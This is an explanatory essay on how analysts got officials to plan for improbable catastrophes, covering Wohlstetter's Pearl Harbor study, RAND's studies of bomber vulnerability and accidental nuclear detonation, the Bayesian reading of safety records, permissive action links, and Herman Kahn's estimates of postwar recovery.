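# Methods for making decision makers take improbable catastrophes seriously, from nuclear strategy to AI

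## Why improbable disasters are hard to plan for

After the Second World War, analysts in the United States developed several methods for making officials examine disasters they preferred to ignore or considered too unlikely to plan for. The analysts looked for weak points in their own side's forces, estimated how bad different outcomes would be, wrote step-by-step accounts of hypothetical crises, and had officials play through invented ones. Much of this work began at two research organisations, the RAND Corporation and the Hudson Institute. RAND began as a US Army Air Forces project, set up in October 1945 to retain wartime scientific expertise, and became an independent non-profit in 1948 with the Air Force as its main client (Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Herman Kahn, a physicist who had studied nuclear war at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. Companies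 and governments later applied the same methods to oil supply, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence.

The methods deal with low-probability catastrophes, which are events that people judge unlikely in any one year but that would do very great harm. People may disagree about how unlikely such an event is, which causes much of the difficulty in planning for it. Roberta Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, wrote one of the most influential accounts of how a well-informed government can fail to foresee such a catastrophe.

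### Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japanese forces attacked the US naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed more than 2,400 Americans, according to The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and officials in Washington expected Japan to move somewhere. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) set out to explain why they had not expected a raid on Hawaii. She worked largely from the 39-volume record of the congressional investigation. The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst* reports that the National Security Agency nevertheless held back the finished manuscript for about five years, until a review under President Kennedy found nothing objectionable in it.

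Wohlstetter explained the surprise at Pearl Harbor with two terms from information theory, signal and noise. *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) defines a signal as evidence that points to an adversary's action or to the intention behind it. Noise is the background of irrelevant or inconsistent evidence, much of it misleading. Anyone can pick out the signals after an attack, but beforehand each one is ambiguous and competes for officials' attention with everything else they have to read. She wrote that the United States failed to anticipate the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant" materials, a conclusion that the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes with approval.

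Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, much of the intelligence reaching American officials concerned other places. Between August and early December 1941, American codebreakers deciphered 59 Japanese messages about ship movements at the Philippines, 23 about the Panama Canal and 20 about Pearl Harbor, according to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books. The Navy's "war warning" of 27 November, reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* from OLLI at George Mason University, named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets, but did not mention Hawaii. Reports from the war in Europe also competed for officials' attention, and three earlier alerts that year, in June, July and October, had passed without an attack.

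Secrecy and vague orders made matters worse. Only a few people saw the decrypted messages, they saw them briefly, and each assumed the others would interpret them the same way. No person or agency had all the signals at once. On 27 November, Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army's commander in Hawaii, received a message saying that hostile action was possible at any moment and that he should report what measures he had taken. He replied that he had alerted his command against sabotage. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, did not tell him to do more.

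Historians still argue over how much the signals revealed. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books held that Wohlstetter was wrong, because no intercept ever mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. On this view, the United States failed at collecting intelligence rather than analysing it, since it had no spies in Japanese government offices, no regular reconnaissance of the Japanese fleet and too few codebreakers. According to War on the Rocks, sources made public in recent decades have also led to a serious re-evaluation of the role of signals intelligence. The reviewer's objection weakens Wohlstetter's claim that the relevant materials were at hand, although she conceded that Washington knew neither the target nor the hour. It matters much less for planning. The same reviewer blames the commanders in Hawaii for neglecting long-range air reconnaissance and failing to alert their forces,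 and they could have taken both precautions without an intercept naming the base if they had treated a raid as a real possibility.

L. B. Kirkpatrick, who reviewed the book for the CIA, thought Wohlstetter was too pessimistic for a different reason. He believed the post-war growth of American intelligence had substantially eliminated many of the weaknesses she described. A central agency can gather scattered reports, but it is less clear that it can make its analysts look for a danger none of them expects.

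### Schelling's foreword

The economist Thomas Schelling devoted the book's foreword, which SKMurphy (2018) excerpts, to that last problem. He called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder". The government had been alert, he wrote, but had expected the wrong thing. He attributed this to a tendency among planners to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

A contingency that nobody has considered seriously looks strange, because nobody has worked through how it might come about. Planners mistake this strangeness for evidence that the event is improbable, when it only reflects what they have spent time on. They then decide that an improbable event does not deserve serious consideration, which would be a poor rule even if their estimate were right, because it ignores how much harm the event would do. And since they do not consider the event, it goes on looking strange. The reasoning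 is circular, so nothing in it would show them an error.

Schelling also pointed out that attacking Pearl Harbor was very risky for Japan, but so was any war with the United States. The raid seemed reckless to people who considered it on its own, but much less so to anyone who supposed that Japan had decided on war and asked what it would do first.

According to *The War Reaches America*, a chapter of a US Army history, senior officials and Army war planners had pointed out the danger to Pearl Harbor from time to time. They lost sight of it in the autumn of 1941, when Washington came to expect attacks much nearer to Japan. This is closer to complacency than to a failure to imagine the danger. Complacency means accepting that a danger exists but assuming without examination that it will not materialise. Schelling's phrase "poverty of expectations" covers both. He did not attribute the problem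 to stupidity. He observed that the planners who matter also handle alliances, budgets and disputes between the armed services, which leads them to focus on a few vivid, simplified dangers.

### Other obstacles

A good briefing might cure unfamiliarity, but often people know about a danger and would rather not think about it. A. R. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an article that the CIA declassified in 1993, described sailing home from China in 1938 on a Japanese ship full of American tourists. The tourists all knew about the massacre at Nanking, but they had just enjoyed a holiday in Japan, and Northridge and his wife found it impossible to discuss the massacre with them. He thought that people believe what they find congenial and reject what they find repugnant, and that American intelligence had made a similar error on a larger scale. A 1967 review, *The Warning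 Of Pearl Harbour*, credits Wohlstetter with observing that under great uncertainty people tend to predict the events they want. Nuclear war was much more unpleasant to think about, and Kahn would argue at length that officials should think about it anyway.

Denial, the refusal to examine a danger, can also come from fatalism. People who think only a transformed world could prevent nuclear war may see little point in studying smaller measures. Zarate and Sokolski present rejecting this attitude as the main aim of Roberta Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, a logician who also worked at RAND. Albert complained in 1963 about people who offered only a choice between destroying the Russians and being destroyed by them, or between disarmament and annihilation. He called these "counsels of desperation, fear of the dark". The couple looked instead for limited steps that would make war less likely.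 But planning for a catastrophe can look like accepting it, and some people thought the couple's approach did harm. Paul Warnke, who had run President Carter's arms control agency, said in 1987 that Albert believed in learning how to fight with nuclear weapons.

Planners also lack past cases to learn from. An insurer can price fire cover from records of many thousands of fires, but no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so nobody can look up how often this happens or what usually comes before it. Northridge remarked that an intelligence officer's "experience tables" are of little use to him. Studying trends does not make up for the missing cases. According to an essay published by DKI APCSS, a US defence studies centre in Hawaii, most approaches to thinking about change fail to identify major surprises, such as Pearl Harbor and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

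Finally, warning people is risky for the person who does it. Schelling's list of the ways governments get surprised includes the watchman who knows his superior will "chew him out" for waking someone senior, and the alarm that has gone off so often that somebody has disconnected it. Wohlstetter argued that false alarms are unavoidable because an adversary can reverse almost any preparation, so an analyst may read the evidence correctly and still see no attack. Even a perfectly calibrated analyst who warns every year of a disaster with a 1% annual chance will seem to have been wrong about 99 times in 100. The warning may also prompt precautions that deter the adversary, which leaves the analyst with no attack to point to as proof. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat warning as a choice between alerting a decision maker now and waiting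 to learn more, and an analyst worried about their career has an additional reason to wait.

### Expected loss and cumulative probability

One reason to plan for improbable disasters is that their expected loss, which is probability multiplied by harm, can be large. Suppose a disaster would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year. By this measure, the disaster deserves more effort than a hazard that reliably kills 5,000 people every year, even though in nearly all years the disaster kills nobody.

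The other calculation shows how small annual chances add up. If p is the chance of the event in one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided that p stays the same and one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of at least one event in n years is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99^30), and about a 50% chance in 69 years. An official who would dismiss a 1% risk might well act on a 26% one, and psychologists have tested in experiments whether stating the risk over the longer period changes what people do.

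Both calculations need a value for p, and people usually disagree about p for the disasters discussed here. Take the same disaster with 10 million deaths. An analyst who puts the annual chance at 1 in 100 gets an expected loss of 100,000 deaths a year, while a colleague who puts it at 1 in 100,000 gets 100. Although they agree about the harm, they differ by a factor of 1,000 on how much attention the danger deserves. Experience will not settle the disagreement quickly. Thirty years without the disaster would be practically certain on the second analyst's estimate, but would still have a 74% chance on the first's. Meanwhile, people can choose a value of p that supports what they already want, whether that is to dismiss the danger or to get money to prevent it.

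When the danger comes from an adversary, its probability can change, partly in response to what the defender does. Schelling pointed out that Japan would have called off the attack on Pearl Harbor if the American fleet had not been there, and Kirkpatrick noted that the Japanese government settled on the plan only at the last minute.

Blum and Paté-Cornell are more hopeful about formal methods. They modeled the Pearl Harbor case with an analyst who assigns a probability to each possible attack and revises it as evidence arrives. In this model, the Japanese fleet's radio silence, which the Americans misinterpreted at the time, carries considerable information. Each attack remained fairly improbable, but the consequences were so large that the results might have been valuable to decision makers, which is a good reason not to discard small probabilities. However, the silence can raise the probability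 of a raid on Hawaii only if the analyst has already listed that raid and given it some chance, and in late November 1941 it was missing from Washington's list.

### Forecasts, scenarios, games and exercises

Analysts have several ways to get planners to consider a neglected danger, and people often confuse these methods. A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how probable an event is, such as "There is a 5% chance that Japan will attack Hawaii this winter." Given many such statements, one can check how accurate the forecaster is.

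A scenario describes hypothetical events that lead to some situation. Its author may think the situation unlikely but still wants readers to examine it. Novels about nuclear war can serve this purpose, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* compares how the wars in several of them begin. In Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon*, for instance, deterrence fails because the United States knows it is the stronger side but the Soviet leaders do not. A reader can learn something about deterrence from this without expecting the plot to come true.

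In a crisis game, teams play governments and respond to one another's moves in an invented crisis. One team might play the Japanese cabinet in 1941 and another Roosevelt and his advisers. Because neither team knows what the other will do, the game can produce a move that no one writing a scenario alone would have thought of.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants decide how to respond to an invented emergency, with or without an opposing team. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators in Hawaii detected the incoming planes, and a lieutenant told them not to worry about it. A month earlier, a facilitator could have presented that situation to the island's officers and asked whom the lieutenant should call and what that person would then do.

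## Two RAND studies of overlooked dangers: exposed bombers and accidental explosions

In the 1950s the United States relied on Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bomber force, to deter a Soviet attack. Two RAND studies examined neglected dangers in this arrangement. Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues asked what would happen if the Soviet Union bombed SAC's bases while the aircraft were on the ground. A few years later the sociologist Fred Iklé, with Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky, asked whether an American weapon might explode by accident or because someone set it off without orders.

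### Bombers on the ground

The first study began in the summer of 1951, when the Air Staff, the planners at Air Force headquarters, asked RAND about the Air Force's bombers. The main bomber, the B-47, could reach targets about 1,750 nautical miles from its base and return, but the Soviet Union's industrial heartland lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) describes how the Air Force had planned to keep most of its bombers on 30 American bases in peacetime. Once war began, the B-47s would fly to about 70 bases overseas. Roughly half would be operating bases, from which the bombers would fly their missions, and the others would be staging bases for shorter stops.

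Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, noted that a bomber force based overseas, closer to its targets, might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based in the United States. They also noted that the Air Force gave such considerations great weight. But this advantage assumes that the bombers survive. If a Soviet attack destroyed 60% of the overseas aircraft, the rest would fly only about as many strikes as the full force based in the United States. With any heavier loss, the overseas plan would be worse.

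The 1954 study therefore compared bases by their distances to the targets, to good entry points through Soviet air defences, to the source of supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack the base. These distances involved trade-offs, since a base close to Soviet targets is usually close to Soviet bombers too. The team worked out how the distances together affected costs and the number of bombers lost to enemy fighters and on the ground. They then tested each plan in a hypothetical atomic war in which the Soviet Union attacks SAC while SAC is carrying out its own mission. They judged the plans by how much destruction the force could still inflict under attack.

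The team started from the plan that the Air Force had drawn up for 1956 and compared it with several alternatives.

| Wartime plan | Bombers lost on the ground | Striking power |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas operating bases, as formerly planned | Serious damage to the majority of the force | Lowest of the plans compared |
| Overseas operating bases with better defences | Fewer, but more than under any plan using US operating bases | Very sensitive to improvements in Soviet weapons |
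| US bases, with refuelling in the air | Fewer | Much reduced by the high cost |
| US bases, with refuelling on the ground overseas | Far fewer than at overseas operating bases | Highest of the plans compared |

The last plan did best because a bomber would spend only a small fraction of its time at the refuelling base. An attack on that base would destroy fuel and runways but would probably miss most of the aircraft. Refuelling in the air also kept bombers away from exposed bases, but it cost considerably more, even after the team included the cost of defending the ground bases and the damage they would suffer. It also had a tactical drawback, because the short routes from America approach the Soviet Union from the north, and bombers using only those routes would let Soviet fighters concentrate there.

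None of this protected the bombers before a war started. In peacetime, every plan kept them in the United States, where a surprise attack could catch them too. Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended flying aircraft and crews away from their bases when warned of an attack, which meant radar had to give more warning and crews had to leave faster.

They were not opposed to overseas bases as such. In a later reply to a critic, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter called the bases indispensable. He objected to leaving the main bomber force on them.

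### What the Air Force did

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work in 1952. According to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the team finished this phase in 1953 and briefed the Air Staff and Air Force commands on it extensively. An Air Staff committee completed its own analysis of the study by September 1953, and the full report followed in April 1954.

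It is harder to say how much the briefings changed. The 1954 report describes the operating-base plan as the "formerly programmed" one, and Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force was moving closer to the system they preferred. Some medium-bomber wings had already adopted refuelling bases. The briefings came before these changes and may have contributed to them. But the report attributes the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons, and SAC had already planned to use its heavy bombers in much the way the report recommended. We can safely conclude only that the study gave the Air Force a detailed case for a change that was already under way.

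Even after that change, RAND found in 1956 that well-planned surprise attacks could prevent the United States from mounting a sizeable retaliatory strike. The radar network had large gaps, especially to the south, and SAC was too slow to evacuate its aircraft even when it had warning. RAND recommended about fifty measures, including extra airfields for recovery after an attack and shelters against missiles. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the defences proposed for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against a ballistic missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

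RAND also explained why earlier exercises had not exposed the danger. In some war games, including ones at the highest level, the Soviet attack devastated the United States, but American bombers still got away and struck back. Officers took this to confirm that their plans would work. But the games' designers had mostly fixed the amount of warning in advance, whereas a real enemy would try to reduce it. They had also tended to send the attackers straight at American defences, which gave the defenders practice, although a real attacker could fly around them. It was complacent to rule out the kind of attack that would have defeated the players.

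RAND also argued that if the Soviet Union could win only by striking first, a large but unprotected SAC would invite it to do so. In warning against the assumption that the enemy would be cautious, RAND cited Roberta Wohlstetter's then-unpublished manuscript on Pearl Harbor.

### Weapons that might explode by accident

Protecting bombers from surprise attack generally meant keeping them readier to fly. RAND's 1956 recommendations included keeping as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Later, partly to guard against a surprise attack, the Pentagon kept B-52s carrying nuclear weapons in the air around the clock, and it stopped only after one crashed in Greenland in January 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Each flight reduced the danger from a surprise attack but created a chance of an accidental explosion, because aircraft crash and crews make mistakes.

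Iklé and two colleagues examined this second danger in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958). No weapon had ever exploded accidentally with a nuclear yield, so they had no cases to count. Instead, they asked how such an explosion could happen, how often weapons were exposed to the necessary conditions, and what people might do to them by mistake or on purpose. A component could fail on its own or because of a fire or crash, a technician could connect the wrong wire, or someone with access could want the weapon to go off.

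Each of these routes has its own measure of exposure. For crashes it is the number of flights with weapons on board, and for sabotage it is the number of people who can reach a weapon. In an invented example, 1,000 people could each set off a weapon alone, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying and succeeding in any year. The chance of an unauthorised explosion would be about 1% a year. If the same people worked in 500 pairs and both members of a pair had to agree, the chance would fall to about 1 in 20 million a year. This second figure assumes that the two people act independently, and it would be far too low if one could threaten or deceive the other.

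The method's main weakness is that the list may be incomplete. *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article in *Nonproliferation Review*, estimates the chance of nuclear war by following three routes to it. It openly leaves out others, including an unauthorised person exploding or launching a weapon, which Iklé's group had studied 55 years earlier.

Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, was also studying accidents at the time, and a 1957 report from the laboratory considered how large a risk would be acceptable. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, explains that its standard was an expected number of American deaths per year comparable to the toll from hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Hellman does not endorse this standard, and checking whether the weapons meet it would still require an estimate of the probability of an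 accident. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* considers the political and military consequences of an explosion, including the possibility that an enemy might stage one and let the United States take the blame.

### What a record without accidents shows

Suppose the Air Force has carried out 10,000 operations with nuclear weapons and none has exploded. The simplest estimate of the risk is the number of accidents divided by the number of operations, which is zero. Few people would accept this as proof that an accident is impossible. *What Are the Odds* raises the same problem for nuclear war, where there is too little data for classical statistical methods.

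A classical statistician can do somewhat better by working out which accident rates are implausible given the record. If the true chance of an accident were about 3 in 10,000 per operation, 10,000 operations would all be safe only 5% of the time, so the statistician can rule out much higher rates with reasonable confidence. But a rate of 3 in 10,000 would make at least one accident in the next 10,000 operations 95% likely. The record is therefore compatible with a future risk anywhere from zero to 95%, a range too wide to be much use to a general.

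Bayesian statistics gives a single answer but requires an additional assumption. The analyst starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the accident rate before seeing the record, and uses the record to revise it. Suppose every operation has the same chance p of an accident. A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

For a given p, the chance of n safe operations in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this comes to 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m safe operations in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m operations are safe, given that the first n were:

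(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of at least one accident in the next m operations is whatever remains:

m/(n + m + 1)

After 10,000 safe operations, the Air Force would face a chance of 10,000/20,001, or about 50%, of at least one accident in the next 10,000. The chance would be about 9% if it planned only 1,000 more operations and about 91% if it planned 100,000, so a good safety record offers little reassurance when operations are about to increase sharply.

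However, the 50% depends heavily on the uniform prior, which is a strange assumption about nuclear weapons. With n = 0 and m = 1, the formula gives one half, so an analyst who held this prior would have thought the first operation had an even chance of ending in an explosion. Madansky also used Bayesian methods, but his approach is usually described as starting from a small prior chance of an accident, such as one in a thousand, instead of a uniform prior.

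A simple family of priors shows what difference this makes. If a larger number B replaces the 1 in the formula, the chance of an accident becomes m/(n + m + B). The prior then favours low accident rates, with a mean of 1/(B + 1), as if the analyst had watched B − 1 safe operations before the record began.

| Belief before the 10,000 safe operations | Chance of an accident in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|
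| Uniform prior | 50% |
| Low rates favoured, average 1 in 1,000 | 48% |
| Low rates favoured, average 1 in 100,000 | 8% |
| Low rates favoured, average 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1% chance that accidents are impossible, otherwise uniform | 0.5% |

Starting from one in a thousand barely changes the answer, because 10,000 safe operations outweigh a belief of that strength, but starting from one in a million changes it by a factor of 50. In the last row, an analyst who gives only a 1% chance to the idea that accidents cannot happen ends up almost convinced of it, because a long safe record is certain if the idea is true and very improbable under the uniform prior. A small change to the assumptions can therefore turn an alarming number into a reassuring one. Still, the calculation shows that 10,000 safe operations alone cannot establish that the next 10,000 will be safe. Any further confidence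 has to come from knowledge of how the weapons work.

The formula also assumes that past and future operations are alike, but the weapons had changed. According to the Department of Defense (1986), crews handling some early models normally kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon, so an accident with the explosives could not cause a nuclear detonation. Safe flights with such weapons are no evidence about later designs with the nuclear material sealed inside. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 past operations had involved the later designs, the uniform prior would give a 91% chance of an accident over the next 10,000.

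The record used in the formula also counts each near miss as one more operation without a nuclear explosion. In January 1958 a B-47 caught fire at a base in Morocco, and the plutonium in its weapon melted into the runway. Three years later a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety official whose memorandum Arms Control Wonk quotes, found that three of the four safety devices on one of its bombs had failed and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. An engineer would learn far more from Goldsboro than from a hundred routine flights, because it showed that one crash could defeat several safeguards at once.

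*Accidental War* (Goldstein and Miller) found that readers of the RAND reports and the newspapers drew opposite conclusions from this sort of history in the 1960s. One group was satisfied, almost to the point of complacency, that the armed services had made accidental explosions impossible. The other pointed to some 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) reported that there had still been no accidental detonation of a nuclear warhead, despite a number of close calls. That is evidence against very high estimates of the risk, but safeguards that people added because they were worried may be part of the reason.

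### Permissive action links

Iklé's group proposed two technical safeguards. One was a lock on the weapon itself to prevent unauthorized use. The other was wider use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing until it has gone through conditions it would normally meet only in real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. These sensors help prevent detonations caused by a storage fire or by a saboteur tampering with the weapon.

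The lock resembles what the US government later called a permissive action link, or PAL, a device that keeps a weapon disabled until someone enters the right code. In a later account, which Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces, Iklé recalled that he had recommended coded locks and a rule that two people always control critical equipment, and that RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon. He said General Curtis LeMay heard about it and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation.

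This is one participant's memory, published decades later, and the surviving documents support only part of it. They confirm that he proposed locks in October 1958. But Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates PALs from 1960 and lists several other efforts from the same years: the Air Force's own nuclear safety study group in 1957 and 1958, environmental sensors for warheads in 1958, and a joint safety paper by the three weapons laboratories between 1957 and 1959. With so many people working on the problem, it is difficult to credit any one memorandum with the result.

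The documents from the Kennedy years also show that members of Congress doubted whether the United States really controlled the nuclear weapons it had placed with allied forces in Europe. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) describes a closed hearing in February 1961 at which Congressman Chet Holifield discussed the Jupiter missiles in Italy. Firing one required Italian cooperation and a key held by an American officer, but Holifield said that the Italians need only hit the officer with a blackjack to get the key. His objection applies to any two-person rule, including Iklé's, but not to a code that the officer has never been told.

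A task force report summarised in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* likewise found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, but recommended steps to stop anyone from seizing weapons assigned to allied forces. It also referred to "permissive links". Kennedy's order of June 1962, National Security Action Memorandum 160, dealt specifically with links for nuclear weapons in NATO. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists two further orders. One, from March 1963, gave the project the highest national priority, and the other, from August 1963, was about a link for Minuteman, a missile based in the United States.

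On this evidence, Iklé's group proposed locks early and helped get officials to discuss unauthorised use. Fear of losing control of weapons in Europe seems to have been a bigger reason for installing PALs. LeMay may well have ordered the changes the Air Force could make by itself, such as the two-person rule, but that would not explain a NATO programme that began under Kennedy.

Installing a lock did not guarantee that it restrained anyone. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?* quotes a writer who asked Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on Minuteman missiles. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential. When the writer told him that everyone had known the combination, McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

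### Did the studies serve Air Force budgets?

RAND depended on the Air Force for money, and the Air Force gained when Congress feared the Soviet Union. An analyst who looks for the worst attack an enemy could make will usually find one, and officials can then use it to argue for more weapons, whatever the analyst intended. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* gives an example from 1952, when RAND analysts briefed senior officials on the effects of the hydrogen bomb. The analysts were horrified by their results, and one of them, Bernard Brodie, had concluded that bombing Soviet cities no longer served any purpose. Few listeners took this in, many were impressed by the bomb's power, and the briefings helped build support for making it.

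RAND anticipated the charge of alarmism in its 1956 report on SAC. It said it had used reasonable-to-low estimates of Soviet strength and mostly deliberately optimistic estimates of American strength, and still found the bombers vulnerable. It estimated that protecting them would cost about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence, with less than $60 million needed immediately. RAND took no position on how many bombers the United States should have, but rejected the idea that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane would deter an attack.

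A simple calculation illustrates the reasoning behind that last point. If 1,000 bombers stand unprotected and 10% survive an attack, 100 can retaliate. If the Air Force gives up 50 of them to pay for warning and shelter, and 40% of the rest survive, 380 can retaliate. This argument is awkward for anyone who just wants a larger fleet. The 1954 study was also inconvenient for its sponsor, because it found that the Air Force's own plan would leave most of the bombers exposed. RAND (1996) attributes this independence to the freedom its founders gave it to set its own research goals, although an organisation is not the best source on its own independence.

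The reply answers the charge of padding budgets better than the charge of feeding fear. RAND used lower Soviet figures than official intelligence did, but if the official figures were much too high, RAND's could have been too high as well. RAND also showed what a Soviet attack could achieve but not that Soviet leaders were likely to order one, and that distinction is easy to lose in a briefing. Still, the remedies cost little compared with the force they protected, and most threatened nobody, so they could be worth buying even if an attack seemed very improbable. The accident study is even harder to explain as a bid for money, because coded locks added no aircraft to the Air Force and gave civilian leaders a way to withhold weapons from its commanders.

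## Herman Kahn's estimates of what a nuclear war would do

RAND's studies of bombers and accidents dealt with how a war might begin, but Herman Kahn, another RAND analyst, wanted to know what would be left of American society afterwards. A team of about 20 people, including Kahn, spent an average of four months each on this question. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) presented their work on shelters, fallout and economic recovery. In 1959 Kahn testified to Congress and lectured at Princeton, and he turned the lectures into a long book, *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). It sold 30,000 copies in hardcover, and many of its critics thought he should never have written it.

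### The belief that nuclear war was impossible

Herman Kahn argued that a war can be horrible and still happen. Many people in the 1950s thought that no government would start an all-out nuclear war, because it would annihilate both sides. This idea was grim but also reassuring, because nobody has to prepare for an impossible war. John Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, quotes Kahn's explanation that people believed it "because they desperately want to believe it". Kahn added that people had been too confident of peace before. In December 1938, Lloyd's of London offered odds of 32 to 1 against a war in 1939, which implies a chance of about 3%. On 7 August 1939, ten of twelve European reporters predicted no war, but Germany invaded Poland on 1 September.

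Kahn argued that deterrence would gradually weaken if people believed that it needed little further thought because nobody would start a nuclear war. In a written statement in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959), he described how this might happen. A government begins with a force that could destroy the enemy in retaliation. Since it expects never to use the force, it settles for one that could only hurt the enemy, then for one that might hurt the enemy, and finally for one that could hurt the enemy only in some conceivable circumstances. This complacency could develop without anyone deciding to disarm.

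The United States also relied on deterrence to prevent more than attacks on its cities. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished between deterring a direct attack, deterring an extreme provocation such as an invasion of Western Europe, and deterring smaller provocations. The threat of mutual destruction might prevent a direct attack. But in an extract printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kahn argued that if the Soviet Union gradually squeezed the Western powers out of Berlin, American negotiators would hint at something very violent but be afraid to spell it out, because no specific threat would be credible.

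### The table of postwar states

Kahn challenged the idea of annihilation mainly with a short table headed "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which paired numbers of American deaths with the time the economy would take to recover. The middle column below is not Kahn's and assumes a population of 180 million, roughly that of the United States in 1960.

| American deaths | Share of the population | Years to economic recovery |
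|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 1 |
| 5 million | 3% | 2 |
| 10 million | 6% | 5 |
| 20 million | 11% | 10 |
| 40 million | 22% | 20 |
| 80 million | 44% | 50 |
| 160 million | 89% | 100 |

In a line below the table, Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He thought most would not, and that they and their descendants could lead normal and happy lives even though there would be much more suffering than before the war.

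The numbers are round and the deaths double in most rows, so they are best read as illustrations. Kahn's testimony to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows the kind of reasoning behind them. He divided the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest cities and a "B country" of everywhere else, which had well over 100 million people and a great deal of wealth. Kahn thought that even if an attack completely destroyed the A country, the B country could probably survive and rebuild it in about ten years. He told the committee that nobody knew how to make this calculation and that he had no faith in it, but that it was the best his team could do.

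The calculation also assumed that everyone had left the cities and that the attack did no other damage. If nobody had left, the same bombs could have killed tens of millions more people while destroying the same buildings. So deaths and recovery times don't have to rise together the way they do in the table.

Kahn estimated in his statement to Congress that, with reasonable preparations, the economy could return to about half its prewar level within a year and to its full prewar level in 5 to 15 years. To get from half to full output by the tenth year, the economy would have to grow by about 8% a year for nine years. Recovery by the fifth year would require about 19% a year. At 3% a year, full recovery would take another 23 years.

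As a precedent for fast recovery, Kahn cited the Soviet Union, which had lost about 10% of its population in the Second World War and, by its own account, about a third of its wealth, yet had recovered by 1951. The share of the population lost is close to that in the row with 20 million deaths. But the Soviet losses came over several years, much of the country stayed outside German control, and its farmers did not have to deal with fallout.

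Kahn's answer to fallout depended on what people would be willing to eat. He was particularly concerned about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that passes from grass to cows to milk and collects in human bones. He suggested sorting food into four grades, each about ten times as contaminated as the one before. Children and pregnant women would get the cleanest food. The worst, about 1,000 times as contaminated, would go only to people over 40 or 50, who would probably die of something else before they developed bone cancer. Kahn expected a price difference of 5 or 10 cents a quart between the two middle grades, but an official at the Atomic Energy Commission told him it would have to be $50. Kahn conceded that if people refused to eat such food, the country would not recover quickly.

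The table is least convincing in its last two rows. If 160 million people died, at least half of them would have to come from the B country, so there would be no largely intact countryside to rebuild the cities. Kahn also admitted that his team had never examined what would happen if radioactivity, the loss of the cities and the death of a third of the population came together. They had considered each separately and believed that the country could cope with it. He thought, with moderate confidence, that the combination would not be decisive in an attack of the size the committee was studying, but he was certain that it would be very important in a larger one.

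### From annihilation to choices

It hardly matters whether the government builds shelters if every nuclear war means annihilation, but a government that can reduce the deaths from 40 million Americans to 20 million can save 20 million lives. Kahn wrote that the survivors would not dance in the streets to celebrate that only 20 million people had died, but that limiting the deaths to that number would still be worthwhile.

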